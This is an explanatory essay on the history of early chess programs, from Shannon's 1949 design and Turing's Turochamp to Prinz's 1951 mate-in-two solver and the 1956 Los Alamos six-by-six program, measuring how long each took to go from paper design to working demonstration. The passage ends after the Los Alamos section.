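# How long early chess programs took to go from paper design to working demonstration, and what that suggests about AI timing

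## What a chess program must do, and what counts as a design and a demonstration

Computer chess, the development of programs that play chess and solve chess problems, began on paper in the 1940s, before machines could run such programs. Chess appealed to computing pioneers as a test problem because the rules are exact, the goal is clear, and a game against a person shows how good the program is. The early proposals and programs left dated records, so one can measure how long it took to get from a worked-out idea to a running program.

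Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, presented the best-known proposal for a chess program to a convention of radio engineers in New York on 9 March 1949. The printed version, *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), mentioned a plan to try a simple strategy on one of the computers then under construction. The first programs to play the whole game date from 1957 and 1958, eight or nine years after the talk. That is a long time, given that Shannon's scheme already covered how to store the board, find the legal moves and choose among them. How much of the gap is real depends on what counts as a design and what counts as a working program, which is easier to judge once we know what the program had to do.

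### The parts of a chess program

In a popular article, *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), Shannon split the job into three parts: representing the chessboard as numbers, finding a strategy for choosing moves, and translating the strategy into a computer's basic instructions. He thought the strategy was the hard part and called the translation "relatively straightforward but tedious".

A chess position is easy to store as numbers. Shannon gave each of the 64 squares a number, with 0 for an empty square, 1 to 6 for White's pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen and king, and −1 to −6 for Black's. One more number records whose turn it is. The program must also store a few facts that the board doesn't show, such as whether the king has already moved, because a king that has moved may no longer castle (a special joint move of king and rook).

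Next the program needs a list of legal moves. For a bishop, which moves diagonally, it adds one to both coordinates of the bishop's square and reads the number stored there. If the number is 0, it records the move and goes one square further. If it finds an enemy piece, it records the capture and stops. If it reaches a piece of its own side or the edge of the board, it stops without recording a move. It then does the same for the other three diagonals. Each kind of piece has a routine like this, and a last check tries every listed move and discards those that would leave the player's own king under attack.

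A machine with only these routines can already play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against random moves and usually gave checkmate within four or five. To do better, the program needs some way of telling a good position from a bad one, and this is the job of the evaluation function: a formula that gives a position a score without looking any further ahead. Shannon's example, in a shorter notation than his, was

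score = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5s + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, b for bishops, n for knights, p for pawns, s for badly placed pawns (doubled, backward or isolated) and m for legal moves. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop, one isolated pawn where Black has none, and 34 legal moves to Black's 28. The score is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.6 = +2.1, so White is ahead by about two pawns. The piece values are standard in chess, but Shannon described the 0.5 and 0.1 as his own rough guesses.

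The formula can be badly wrong in the middle of an exchange. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to capture White's queen in return, the score shows White nine points up, but that lead disappears one move later. The program has to look ahead to account for exchanges and threats.

A chess program looks ahead by trying each of its own moves, then each of the opponent's replies, and scoring the resulting positions. Under the minimax rule, it chooses the move that leaves it with the best score for itself after the opponent's best reply. In the small example below, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. High scores are good for White.

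| White's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Score after reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | +6 | +1 |
| B | +9 | −7 | +3 | −7 |
| C | 0 | +2 | −6 | −6 |

Move B leads to the best position in the table, +9, but Black chooses the reply and will choose the one that leads to −7. Each move is therefore worth the lowest score in its row, and White plays A, whose lowest score is the highest of the three. (Shannon's diagram has the same shape and the same three values.) In symbols, White chooses the move i that maximizes the minimum over j of f(i, j), where j runs over Black's replies and f is the evaluation function. To look further ahead, the program alternates more layers of maximum and minimum and works backwards from the last layer.

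Programmers call one move by one side a ply, so the table above is two plies deep. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces the word to Arthur Samuel, who wrote a famous checkers program. The term avoids confusion, since chess players usually count a White move and Black's reply together as one move. When Shannon writes of looking three moves ahead for each side, he means six plies.

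### Why looking ahead is expensive

A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves, a figure that Shannon took from the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot's counts in master games. So there are 30 positions to score at one ply, 900 at two, 27,000 at three and 30⁴ = 810,000 at four. In general, W moves in each position and a depth of D plies give Wᴰ positions, so a small change in W can change the total a lot. Marsland puts the average at about 35 moves, which gives 1.5 million positions at four plies, nearly double the total for 30 moves.

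At six plies Shannon reckoned on about a billion positions. Even at a millionth of a second for each, which he thought very optimistic, the machine would need more than 16 minutes per move. Searching to the end of the game would give perfect play, but with some 10¹²⁰ possible games it would take, in his words, "over 10⁹⁰ years" to find the first move. (That is modest. His own assumptions work out at about 10¹⁰⁶.)

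Real machines of the 1950s were far slower than one position per microsecond. *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704* (1958), a Computer History Museum catalogue entry, describes an educational film in which one of the first full-game programs examines 2,800 positions in eight minutes, or about six a second. At that rate 810,000 positions would take around 39 hours. The comparison is crude, because that program spent part of its time choosing which moves to examine, and a simpler one would have examined positions faster. Even so, a program that examined every position four plies deep could not have finished a game in an evening on that machine.

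Strong human players avoid the problem by considering very few of the possible positions. One master whom de Groot asked to think aloud considered 44 positions before choosing a move. In *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs* (1964), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, found that existing programs searched anywhere from about 50 positions to about 800,000. A program can search fewer positions by leaving out moves that look pointless, at the risk of leaving out the winning one, or by alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves that cannot change the minimax result.

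### What there was to run it on

All of this assumes a stored-program computer, which holds its instructions in the same memory as its data. On some earlier electronic machines, the staff set up each new problem by plugging cables. That was tolerable for one long calculation repeated many times, but a chess program doesn't follow one fixed sequence. Shannon's had ten routines, with a master routine calling the others repeatedly in an order that depended on the position.

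The first stored-program computer, the Manchester "Baby", ran its first program on 21 June 1948, less than nine months before Shannon's talk. Its builders made it to test a new kind of memory, and it held 1,024 bits (binary digits). Shannon estimated that a six-ply search would need about 3,000 bits for positions and intermediate results, plus space for the program itself. So the Baby, the only machine that had clearly shown the stored-program principle by early March 1949, was too small for his scheme.

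Other stored-program computers followed slowly. *Manchester University "Baby" Computer and its Derivatives, 1948-1951*, on the engineering-history wiki ETHW, rejects the claims that several other machines came before the Baby. It counts only two later rivals as operational stored-program computers, BINAC in the United States (March 1949) and EDSAC in Cambridge (May 1949). The Baby's larger successor, the Manchester Mark 1, was working by April 1949. A timeline from Hofstra University adds three for 1950, SEAC in April, the Pilot ACE in May and SWAC in the summer.

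Few computers were built in the 1940s. Someone on a mailing list for historians of computing posted a list of every computer built between 1940 and 1950 and asked what was missing. It had fifteen entries, eight of them from before the Baby. Hemmendinger, a retired computer scientist, added a few more, including the Pilot ACE. Even a university with a computer could be without it for months. According to ferut.ca's *Who was First?*, Manchester shut down its Mark 1 in August 1950 to await a re-engineered version from the manufacturer Ferranti, and the new machine arrived the following February.

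### Designs, demonstrations and delays

A *design* here is a written description of a chess program detailed enough that someone else could code it or follow it by hand. Shannon's paper qualifies, although he outlined the routines without writing the computer orders. A passage that Norbert Wiener published in 1948, which Newell and Simon quote at length, is better called a sketch. Wiener described minimax search two or three moves deep and said that captures and checks should receive sensible values, but he didn't give those values or explain how to store a board or list moves. A programmer would have had to invent most of the program.

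In a *hand simulation*, a person carries out a program's rules with pencil and paper. This can show that the rules are complete and produce sensible moves, but not that the program fits in a machine's memory or finishes in a reasonable time, which were the open questions around 1950. Shannon guessed that the designer of his program would need several weeks to work out a move that the machine would find in minutes.

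A *demonstration* is a documented run on a real machine in which the program did what its design specified. It is *public* if outsiders saw it, played against it or read a report of it; the 1958 film easily qualifies. The *delay* is the time from a dated design to a dated demonstration.

The dates of the design and the demonstration both depend on which event is counted. Shannon's manuscript is dated October 1948, he gave the talk in March 1949, and the paper was published in March 1950, so the design date alone can vary by seventeen months. Sources also differ on the first program. Newell and Simon date it to 1957, excluding hand simulations and programs for endgames. They cite the Los Alamos program, which played on a cut-down board and which Los Alamos National Laboratory's *MANIAC and Los Alamos Chess* (2023) dates to 1956. History of Information, an online reference work, identifies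 the first complete chess program as the one in the film, by Alex Bernstein and colleagues at IBM, and dates it to around 1957. Marsland describes the first full working program as "reported in 1958". The Chess Programming Wiki begins its account of working computer programs in 1951, with one by Dietrich Prinz that solved chess problems. These sources hardly disagree about what happened, but they date different events, and some use the date a program ran while others use the date of publication.

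At least five events could serve as the end point, and they required programs to do quite different things. Prinz's program solved mates in two, problems in which White must force checkmate by the second move. That takes a stored board, a list of moves and a search of about three plies, but no evaluation function, since each line either ends in mate or does not. The program therefore left out the part Shannon thought hardest, so it is a weak test of his design. The Los Alamos program did have to evaluate unfinished positions, but it played on a six-by-six board without bishops or castling, so it had fewer moves to list and a smaller tree to search.

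Playing the full game, with moves chosen by some strategy, is the end point closest to Shannon's proposal; he regarded merely legal play as trivial. Tournament play adds opponents the programmers did not pick and games that must be finished in front of other people. Eight programs entered the first computer tournament, in New York in 1970, and the Chess Programming Wiki's *History* dates the world computer championship from 1974. The last end point is beating the human world champion, as IBM's Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov in 1997. The delay from Shannon's talk ranges from about two years to forty-eight, depending on which of the five end points is used.

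There is no natural milestone between playing a full game and beating the world champion, only a slow climb in strength. The Elo rating, computed from game results, is an unusually good measure of that strength. Only differences between ratings matter. A player rated d points above an opponent should score, on average, 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A lead of 200 points means about 76% of the points, and a lead of 400 about 91%. A beginner is rated near 800 and a world champion near 2800, so the beginner should score roughly one point in 100,000 games against the champion. Marsland, writing before any program had beaten a world champion in a match, gives 2500 on the American version of the scale as the level at which a player may reasonably hope to become a grandmaster.

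## The designs on paper before 1951

Several people besides Shannon designed chess programs in the 1940s. Konrad Zuse in Germany had written chess routines by 1945, and two British pairs, Donald Michie with Shaun Wylie and Alan Turing with David Champernowne, had devised rival sets of rules by the end of 1948. All of this stayed on paper, since no computer ran a chess program until November 1951. The designs vary a lot in how much work they left for a programmer and in how certain their dates are.

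### An endgame machine and a theorem

Long before this, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo had built a machine that played one chess ending, king and rook against a lone king. The machine played the side with the rook, and Shannon wrote that it forced checkmate in a few moves however its opponent played. According to *The History Of Computer Chess*, a light bulb signalled illegal moves and a recorded voice announced "jaque mate" at the end.

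Accounts date the machine to 1912 or 1914. Shannon gave 1914 and cited an article by Vigneron from that year. The machine may well have been built in 1912, but the article makes 1914 the safer date for a public demonstration.

Torres Quevedo could build his machine because it handled only a very small part of chess. Three pieces can stand on a chessboard in at most 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways, and a short list of rules gives a satisfactory move in all of them, with no need to look ahead. Shannon estimated that the full game has roughly 10⁴³ possible positions. We know Torres Quevedo's design only as a finished machine, so we can't measure a delay between design and demonstration.

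At about the same time, the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a result (1913) which, in its modern form, states that in any chess position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. The usual proof works backwards from the end of every possible game. A position with White to move is a win for White if some move leads to a position already marked as a win; failing that, it is a draw if some move leads to a draw; otherwise it is lost. This is an unbounded solution, meaning a program that would play perfectly on a computer of unlimited power but cannot run on a real one. Turing thought the procedure practical for noughts and crosses but of only academic interest for chess. The minimax programs of the 1940s use the same procedure but stop after a few plies and substitute an estimate for the known result, so the design work was mainly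 in choosing that estimate and deciding where to stop.

### Zuse's routines and Machiavelli

Zuse, who built some of the earliest computers, wrote his chess routines between 1941 and 1945 in Plankalkül, a programming language he had invented. No computer could run the language, so a programmer would have had to translate the routines first. Zuse did not publish the full manuscript until 1972, long after other people had written chess programs. It is also unclear whether the routines were enough to play a game. A formal notation can state exactly how a bishop moves, but a chess program also needs a rule for choosing between legal moves.

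Michie and Wylie's program, Machiavelli, did have such a rule. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Machiavelli* dates it to 1947–48 and describes it as a one-ply analyser, which examined each of its own moves but none of the replies. To compensate, its evaluation covered many factors, including material, control of the centre and of the squares around the king, pieces left open to capture, and "swap-off" values, the net results of series of captures on one square. If a rook takes a pawn and another pawn can take the rook, the series loses the first player four points (5 − 1). The program can work that out by comparing attackers with defenders, without playing the moves. With only one ply to search, Machiavelli took little computation to run, by hand or by machine.

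The date of Michie and Wylie's program is less well documented. Michie described its features in a 1961 article with the biologist John Maynard Smith, about thirteen years after it was designed. Maynard Smith had written a one-ply analyser, SOMA, and later combined the two programs as SOMAC, whose rules appeared in a 1966 book. With a look-ahead of two, SOMAC supposedly played like a mediocre human. So the ideas were workable, but a programmer in 1950 who didn't know Michie or Wylie had no description of them to work from.

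### Turochamp

Turing had been thinking about mechanical chess since at least 1941, when colleagues at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, saw him experiment with minimax. Copeland and Proudfoot note in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer* that he predicted in a 1945 report that computers would play "very good chess", though he gave no method with the prediction.

In the late summer of 1948, Turing and Champernowne, a mathematical economist, tried out a set of rules that became known as Turochamp. The Manchester Baby, an early computer, had run its first program that June. Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, and the former world champion Garry Kasparov are therefore not quite right to call Turochamp a program written a few years before computers existed (Friedel and Kasparov (2017), in *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*).

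A worse problem with the 1948 date is that the original rules are lost. The surviving sources are a letter Champernowne wrote in 1980 and Turing's essay *Digital computers applied to games* (1953), published five years after the trial, and they disagree. Champernowne remembered 10 points for a pawn, 30 for a knight or a bishop, 50 for a rook and 100 for a queen, with one point for every extra square a piece could move to. In the essay, a bishop is worth half a pawn more than a knight, and mobility is scored by its square root. Perhaps Turing revised the rules in between, or perhaps Champernowne misremembered them (he called his own memory of the details "infuriatingly weak").

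The typescript of the essay is undated. In it, Turing remarked that if nobody had yet made a machine solve chess problems, this was only because there was something better to do. He seems to have written this before November 1951, when Dietrich Prinz's program solved a chess problem. But the typescript also contains a game that Friedel and Kasparov date to 1952, so at least part of it is later. The published rules are therefore a version from about 1952 of a design from 1948.

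They work as follows, with the machine playing White:

1. It examines every White move and every Black reply.
2. After that it follows only what Turing called "considerable" moves: recaptures, captures of an undefended piece, captures of a more valuable piece by a less valuable one, and checkmate. A position with no considerable moves left is "dead".
3. It scores a dead position by dividing White's material by Black's, with a pawn at 1, a knight at 3, a bishop at 3½, a rook at 5 and a queen at 10.
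4. It works backwards by minimax. Where the only moves under study are captures, the side to move may decline them all, and the position then takes the value of the material on the board.
5. If several moves share the best value, it picks the one with the highest "position-play value", a separate score for the position directly after White's move.

Dividing instead of subtracting makes the program exchange pieces when it is ahead. Suppose White has 20 points of material and Black has 15. If they exchange rooks, White has 15 and Black 10. The difference is still 5, but the ratio has risen from 1.33 to 1.5.

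In a quiet position most moves leave the material unchanged, so the last step often decides. The position-play value adds up these terms:

| Feature | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Mobility of each white piece, king included | square root of its number of moves, a capture counting as two |
| White rook, bishop or knight | +1.0 if defended, +1.5 if defended twice |
| Exposure of the white king | minus the square root of the number of moves a queen would have from the king's square |
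| Castling | +1.0 if still possible later, +1.0 more if possible next move, +1.0 more for doing it |
| Each white pawn | +0.2 per rank advanced, +0.3 if a piece other than a pawn defends it |
| Black king | +1.0 for a threat of checkmate, +0.5 for check |

Turing called his chess program a caricature of his own play. He said it had no defence against forks (one piece attacking two at once) and was useless in the endgame, for which he thought a program needed a different set of rules.

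### The hand-simulated game and the reconstruction

Champernowne's wife, a beginner, lost to the rules in their first trial in 1948. In the recorded game, played in Manchester in 1952, Turing carried out the rules by hand against Alick Glennie, a computer scientist, and lost in 29 moves. Friedel and Kasparov give the time per move as more than half an hour in one place and as fifteen to twenty minutes in another. At those rates, the game took between about seven and more than fourteen hours of arithmetic.

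Even the moves are uncertain. The typescript and the printed book agree for twenty moves. In the typescript, White then recaptures with a pawn and Black eventually gives checkmate, while in the book White recaptures with a bishop and ends by losing the queen. Friedel and Kasparov assume that Turing corrected the typescript afterwards. His notes to the typescript version describe the program's failings well. He wrote "Heads in the sand!" about two rook moves and "Fiddling while Rome burns" about a pawn capture made while Black was closing in on the king.

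Turing began coding both Turochamp and Machiavelli for the Ferranti Mark 1 at Manchester, but had finished neither when he died in 1954. Aside from whether the machine could have run Turochamp, he had other uses for it. Copeland and Proudfoot record that he began studying biological growth on it in 1951. He also may not have thought the program would prove much. He held that a digital computer with enough storage can always do a calculation once someone has explained it unambiguously in English. On that view, the essay had already settled whether a computer could play a tolerable game.

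Nobody seems to have tested the claim until 2004, when Mathias Feist, a programmer at ChessBase, turned the published rules into a chess engine. The engine did not reproduce the Glennie game. Friedel and Kasparov's text mentions ten deviations, though their annotated score marks eleven. The first is on move one, where Turing advanced his king's pawn two squares and the engine advanced it one.

The two-square move earns 0.4 for the pawn and the one-square move earns 0.2. After the two-square move, a queen on the king's square could move to two squares, so the penalty for exposure is √2 ≈ 1.4. After the one-square move, it could move to only one, so the penalty is √1 = 1. Everything else is equal, so the totals are −1.0 and −0.8, and the one-square move wins by 0.2 under Turing's own rules. According to Feist, Turing never worked out the alternative because he could see, as a chess player,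 that the king was in no danger, and so assumed that the moves differed only in the credit for the pawn.

Some of the other deviations involve material. On move five, Turing developed a bishop to a square where White would lose a pawn in a series of captures. The engine put the bishop three squares further along the same diagonal, where the same series would lose Black's queen for a knight and a pawn.

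After looking for a bug for some weeks, the company consulted Ken Thompson, co-creator of Unix and a pioneer of computer chess, who wrote his own program from Turing's description. According to Friedel and Kasparov, it produced most of the same deviations; ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales* says it "duplicated" them. Friedel then telephoned Michie, who told him to look for the bug in Turing, since Turing was interested in the general principle and not in details. Friedel and Kasparov support this with Champernowne's admission that he and Turing had been "a bit slapdash", though his letter is about the 1948 trial, not the 1952 game.

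They also suggest that Turing was using alpha-beta pruning without knowing it, because he didn't calculate moves that looked inferior. This seems wrong, because alpha-beta skips a move only when it provably cannot change the result, and Turing skipped one that would have changed it.

Kasparov played the finished engine at a conference in Manchester in 2012 and beat it in 16 moves. For dating the design, it matters more that two programmers, half a century later, wrote separate programs from a few printed pages and got mostly the same moves. That is a much better test of a design than the Glennie game, because a person simulating a program fills the gaps with common sense and may not notice. Turing's description still left gaps, including how deep to search. He wrote in one sentence that the full search stops after Black's first reply, but his definition of a dead position can be read as requiring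 another ply, and Friedel described the prescribed search as three plies deep.

### Shannon's paper

Shannon's design has much better dates. His paper ends with the date October 8, 1948, within weeks of the first Turochamp trial. *Philosophical Magazine* received it in November 1949, eight months after the New York talk, and printed it in March 1950. No dated manuscript from the time survives for any of the other designs, and none of them reached print before 1951.

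He was also the only one of the two, Turing being the other, to describe the program as a program. Ten routines share the work:

| Routine | Task |
|---|---|
| T0 | makes a given move and produces the new position |
| T1 to T6 | list the moves of a pawn, knight, bishop, rook, queen or king |
| T7 | lists all legal moves, using T1 to T6 |
| T8 | calculates the evaluation function |
| T9 | runs the other routines and chooses the move by minimax |

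A move is encoded as two squares of six bits each, 12 bits in all, with three more if a pawn promotes. T0 empties the first square, writes the piece into the second, handles promotion and castling, and changes the number that records whose turn it is.

Shannon estimated that a search of six plies would need 3,000 bits of working memory. The program would keep three positions (about 800 bits), five lists of 30 moves at 12 bits a move (1,800 bits), and the best choices so far (about 200 bits). He rounded the total up from 2,800, and it doesn't include the program itself. At his estimate of 16 minutes a move, the machine's half of a 40-move game would take about ten hours.

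The program described so far is what he called type A, which follows every line to the same depth and then evaluates. He thought it would be slow, and would play badly because it stops at the fixed depth even if a king is in check or a queen is about to be captured. His type B strategy adds two functions. The first, g, tests whether a position is quiet enough to evaluate. It equals 1 if a piece is under attack from a less valuable one, or has more attackers than defenders, or if a check is available from a square that the opponent controls. The program would follow each line until g was 0, but always for at least two moves and never for more than about ten. The second function, h, rates whether a move is worth exploring. Checks, captures, attacks and developing moves rate high, defensive moves medium and the rest low. The rating a move needs rises with depth, so the program tries all its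 own first moves but only the more forceful replies, and fewer moves still after that.

Turing's dead positions and considerable moves serve the same purposes as Shannon's g and h, respectively, and the two men seem to have arrived at these ideas independently. Turing gave a definite list of considerable moves, but Shannon gave no numbers for h and did not say what level a move had to reach. Shannon also sketched a more ambitious program that would recognize typical situations, such as a pinned piece (one that cannot move without exposing something more valuable behind it), and use them to find candidate moves. He admitted that this would need a formidable analysis of the game.

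He also did not code any of it. His outline left out *en passant* (a special pawn capture), draws by repetition and the endgame. He offered the evaluation formula only as an illustration. An appendix lists many more terms, including doubled rooks, advanced knights and attacks on the squares around the king, and he wanted to set their weights by experiment.

The step-by-step outline of T9, as usually reprinted, also contains a mistake. The program compares Black's replies and rejects the one with the *smaller* score, but it should reject the larger, since high scores favour White. A program that followed this step literally would always assume that Black chooses the reply most helpful to White. In the nine-position example given earlier, it would choose move B for the possible +9, although Black's best reply leads to −7. The formula a few pages before is correct, so a careful programmer would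 have caught the mistake, probably on first running the program.

Shannon planned a trial on a real computer, but no report of it seems to have appeared, and the usual histories credit the first programs to other people. The trial probably never happened or came to nothing.

### How people took the proposals in 1950

At a symposium in 1950, the psychiatrist Eliot Slater reported testing Shannon's evaluation terms against the results of real games (Slater, in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*). He took the true value of a kind of position to be (w − b)/(w + d + b), where w, d and b are the numbers of White wins, draws and Black wins from it. An extra pawn at move 20 had a value of +0.27 if White had it and −0.21 if Black did. This method could set the weights without a computer, at least for features that can be counted.

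The replies in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper* (MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing) were not all encouraging. MacDonald thought Shannon had made his point by analysis and doubted the value of actually building a chess machine. Stumpers had discussed the paper with Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, and both doubted that the machine would play better than an average club player. I. J. Good, a statistician, suggested that the program should raise its standard for a forceful move when its clock was running low. Turing objected to Slater's emphasis on mobility. He argued that winning players may have more moves available without winning because of them, just as successful men may send more shirts to the laundry without succeeding because of it.

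He also asked for more experiments and less talk. He told them that programming a computer would be rewarding, but "not everyone has a computer", so he recommended paper machines, which needed only a board, a set of pieces and perhaps a pencil. He apparently added that he and Shannon had both made some.

### Which designs were ready for a programmer

| Design | Worked out | In print | Look-ahead | Left for the programmer |
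|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavelli | 1947–48 | 1961 | 1 ply | everything, unless the inventors helped |
| Turochamp | 1948, surviving version about 1952 | 1953 | 2 plies, then captures | board storage, move routines, endgame |
| Shannon, type A | October 1948 | March 1950 | fixed; 6 plies in his example | machine orders, *en passant*, final weights, endgame |
| Shannon, type B | October 1948 | March 1950 | varies with the position | all of the above and the numbers for h |

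In an interview recorded in 2011, Web of Stories' *A short history of chess playing machines*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, recalled that Shannon's paper described "exactly how to make such a machine" and that computers were simply too slow. His memory for detail was shaky (he credited the six-by-six program to Newell and Simon), and "exactly" is too strong. He was close to right about type A, though type B was still a research problem. A competent programmer could have filled the gaps in the March 1950 paper's type A design without inventing anything, since any chess manual gives the missing rules and Shannon's rough weights would have been good enough for a first attempt.

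Feist and Thompson showed that Turochamp is the more complete set of instructions for choosing a move, but outsiders could not read it until 1953. Before then, only Turing or someone he chose to tell could have coded it.

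## The first programs that ran, 1951 to 1962

Dietrich Prinz got the first chess program running in November 1951. He had learned to program at seminars that Turing and his colleague Cicely Popplewell gave in Manchester, but he coded neither Turing's rules nor Shannon's. His program solved chess problems but couldn't play a game. The first programs that could play one ran at Los Alamos in 1956, on a reduced board, and at IBM in 1957, on the full board. Two more American projects followed, but neither had a complete game to show when its authors first described it.

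| Program | Computer | First run | First report | What it did | Look-ahead | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prinz | Ferranti Mark 1 | November 1951 | 1952 | solved mates in two | every move, to the end of the problem | about 15 minutes for one problem |
| Los Alamos | MANIAC I | 1956 | January 1957 | played on a 6 × 6 board | every move, 4 plies | 10 to 20 minutes a move |
| Bernstein | IBM 704 | 1957 | 1958 | played the full game | 7 moves per position, 4 plies | about 8 minutes a move |
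| Newell, Shaw and Simon | JOHNNIAC | unfinished in 1958 | 1958 | full game planned, opening first | moves that serve a goal, until quiet | an hour or more a move (estimate) |
| Kotok and McCarthy | IBM 7090 | by 1962 | 1962 | played parts of four full-board games | selected moves | 5 to 20 minutes a move |

### Prinz's problem solver

Prinz, who ran computer development at Ferranti, hoped that chess would suggest methods for logistical problems in other fields. According to one account, he started in 1949, but Ferranti's machine, the Mark 1, was not ready until February 1951, so any earlier work must have been on paper or on the university's prototype. He and Turing soon concluded that no program for the Mark 1 could play a whole game, and Prinz turned to mate-in-two problems.

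Some accounts say that Turochamp directly inspired Prinz's program. Others point to a 1950 magazine article on chess and noughts and crosses by Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory. That article can't explain a start in 1949, though it may have shaped the version that finally ran. Turing taught Prinz and discussed the project with him, so he probably had some influence on it. But the program's method did not come from Turochamp, since it tried every move and had no evaluation function or rule for picking out promising captures.

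The Chessprogramming wiki's *Mate-in-two* reproduces his flow diagram, which has four levels:

1. Take White's next first move. If none is left, the problem has no solution.
2. Take Black's next reply. If none is left, every reply has led to mate, and White's first move is the answer.
3. Take White's next second move. If none is left, Black's reply avoids mate, so White's first move fails and the program returns to step 1.
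4. Look for a legal move for Black. If there is one, White has not given mate, and the program returns to step 3. If there is none, it counts the position as mate and returns to step 2 to try Black's next reply.

The program used the same code for all four levels. Before going a level deeper, it copied its list of pieces and its map of the squares to a magnetic drum, and it fetched them back on the way up. To find out whether a king was in check, it worked outwards from the king's square. For example, it tested whether each square a knight's move away was on the board, was occupied and held an enemy knight.

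Prinz simplified the rules to save time. He left out castling, the pawn's two-square first move, *en passant* and promotion. The program also didn't distinguish checkmate from stalemate, a draw in which a player has no legal move but is not in check. Step 4 above only tests whether Black can move, so the program could report a draw as a win. Users had to choose problems in which these omissions didn't matter.

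In the known test problem, White has a king, a rook and a pawn. Black's king is in the corner, shut in by a bishop and two pawns. White wins by moving the rook to a square where a pawn can take it. If the pawn takes it, White's pawn advances and gives mate. If Black moves the bishop instead, the rook captures a pawn and gives mate. The program found the winning move on its thirteenth attempt. It had no means of ranking moves by how promising they were, so it first tried a pawn capture and then eleven other rook moves, starting with those along the back rank.

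Prinz's program tried about 450 moves, around 100 of them illegal, at some two seconds each. That comes to the 15 minutes Prinz reported for the whole problem, which some accounts mistakenly give as the time per move. Most instructions on the Mark 1 took about a millisecond, so the machine could run roughly 2,000 of them in two seconds. The program spent much of that time on tests and on transfers between the drum and the fast memory, with nine transfers for every chess move.

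Prinz described the program in "Robot Chess", published in the journal *Research* in 1952, and B. V. Bowden covered it in his book *Faster Than Thought* the next year. Bowden thought that a machine programmed this way had no realistic chance of competing with a person. The Turing scholar Jack Copeland's comparison of the program to the Wright brothers' first flight seems generous, since the Wrights flew again and Prinz never used his program again once it worked. He had other duties at Ferranti, and he thought that a slightly harder problem would probably take hours. The program did what Prinz had designed it to do, and although the code is now lost, the demonstration is well documented because he published the method, the test problem and the time.

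### How things stood in 1953

*Computers and Automata*, a survey that Shannon submitted in July 1953, suggests that the news had not spread far. He wrote that people had built many machines that looked up the right move in a table or calculated it from an exact formula, but only a few that applied rough general principles to a game with no known solution, as a chess player must. In his discussion of game-playing machines he named no chess program that had run, although Prinz's article had appeared the year before. He may not have seen the article, or he may have thought that a problem solver didn't belong in that discussion.

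Shannon did report a working program for draughts (checkers), written by the British programmer Christopher Strachey. It looked a few moves ahead and applied minimax to the resulting positions, which Shannon noted was close to his own proposal for chess. He printed a game between the program and Strachey, with Strachey's comments. The program took advantage of Strachey's mistakes well enough, but it sometimes chose at random among moves it scored as equal, and near the end Strachey wrote that the strategy was "failing badly". Shannon still thought the program played better than many people.

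Strachey's draughts program matters for dating chess programs because, by the middle of 1953, it had run the central part of Shannon's design, search followed by scoring and minimax, on a general-purpose computer. This tested the principle, although chess pieces move in more complicated ways than draughts pieces and a chess player usually has more moves to choose from.

Shannon had been building special-purpose devices. He and E. F. Moore had made an electrical network that played the board game Hex and won about 70% of its games when it moved first. He had also made a mechanical mouse that learned its way through a maze. He mentioned no attempt to code his own chess program.

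### Los Alamos chess

The first program to play a simplified form of chess ran in 1956 on MANIAC I, a computer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The Chessprogramming wiki credits the program to six scientists from the hydrogen bomb project, including the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Paul Stein. They cut the board to six squares by six and removed the bishops, castling and the pawn's two-square first move.

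On this board the program searched four plies deep and scored each final position by adding a value for material to a value for mobility. Newell, Shaw and Simon, in *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958, reprinted 1988), called it "an almost perfect example" of the type A system Shannon had specified. The program took only about 600 words of machine code.

Stein and Ulam chose the small board to save time. Los Alamos National Laboratory quotes them as saying that they wanted the machine to look two moves ahead for each side and still answer within a reasonable time. They estimated that the smaller board made the search 16 times faster. This is 2⁴, so they apparently assumed that it halved the number of choices at each of the four plies. They reported ten minutes a move, so by their estimate the same search on a full board would have taken two hours and 40 minutes.

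Their factor looks too high. A player has about 22 moves in an average position in Los Alamos chess and about 35 in ordinary chess, so the small board reduces the search by a factor of (35/22)⁴, or about 6.4. Even with this lower factor, a move on the full board would have taken more than an hour, and a 40-move game a couple of days of continuous computing.

Other accounts give 12 or 20 minutes a move. Ten to twelve is probably the better range, since Stein and Ulam were there, and 20 may describe complicated positions. At 11,000 operations a second, MANIAC could do about eight million operations in 12 minutes. There are roughly 234,000 positions at the fourth ply (22⁴), so it had about 34 operations for each. The program needed so few partly because it updated the material and mobility totals when it made a move and again when it took the move back, instead of recounting them in every position.

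MANIAC played three games. It played the first against itself and the second against Martin Kruskal, a Princeton mathematician and strong player, who started without his queen. Kruskal won in 38 moves, giving mate with a queen promoted from a pawn. In 2023 Roger Sayle showed that the machine could have forced a win within 21 moves from its first reply, but that win was 41 plies long and the program could search only four plies ahead.

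The third opponent was a laboratory assistant who had learned the rules a week earlier for the match. MANIAC won in 23 moves, the first time a computer had beaten a person at any form of chess. The win is weak evidence of strength, because someone who learned the rules a week ago is about the easiest opponent possible, other than one who moves at random. It did show that the program could finish a game and exploit a beginner's mistakes.

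The demonstration was public. One opponent came from outside the laboratory, and Stein and Ulam published an account, "Experiments in Chess on Electronic Computing Machines", in the magazine *Chess Review* in January 1957. The trade magazine *Computers and Automation* carried an article by them under the same title in September 1957.

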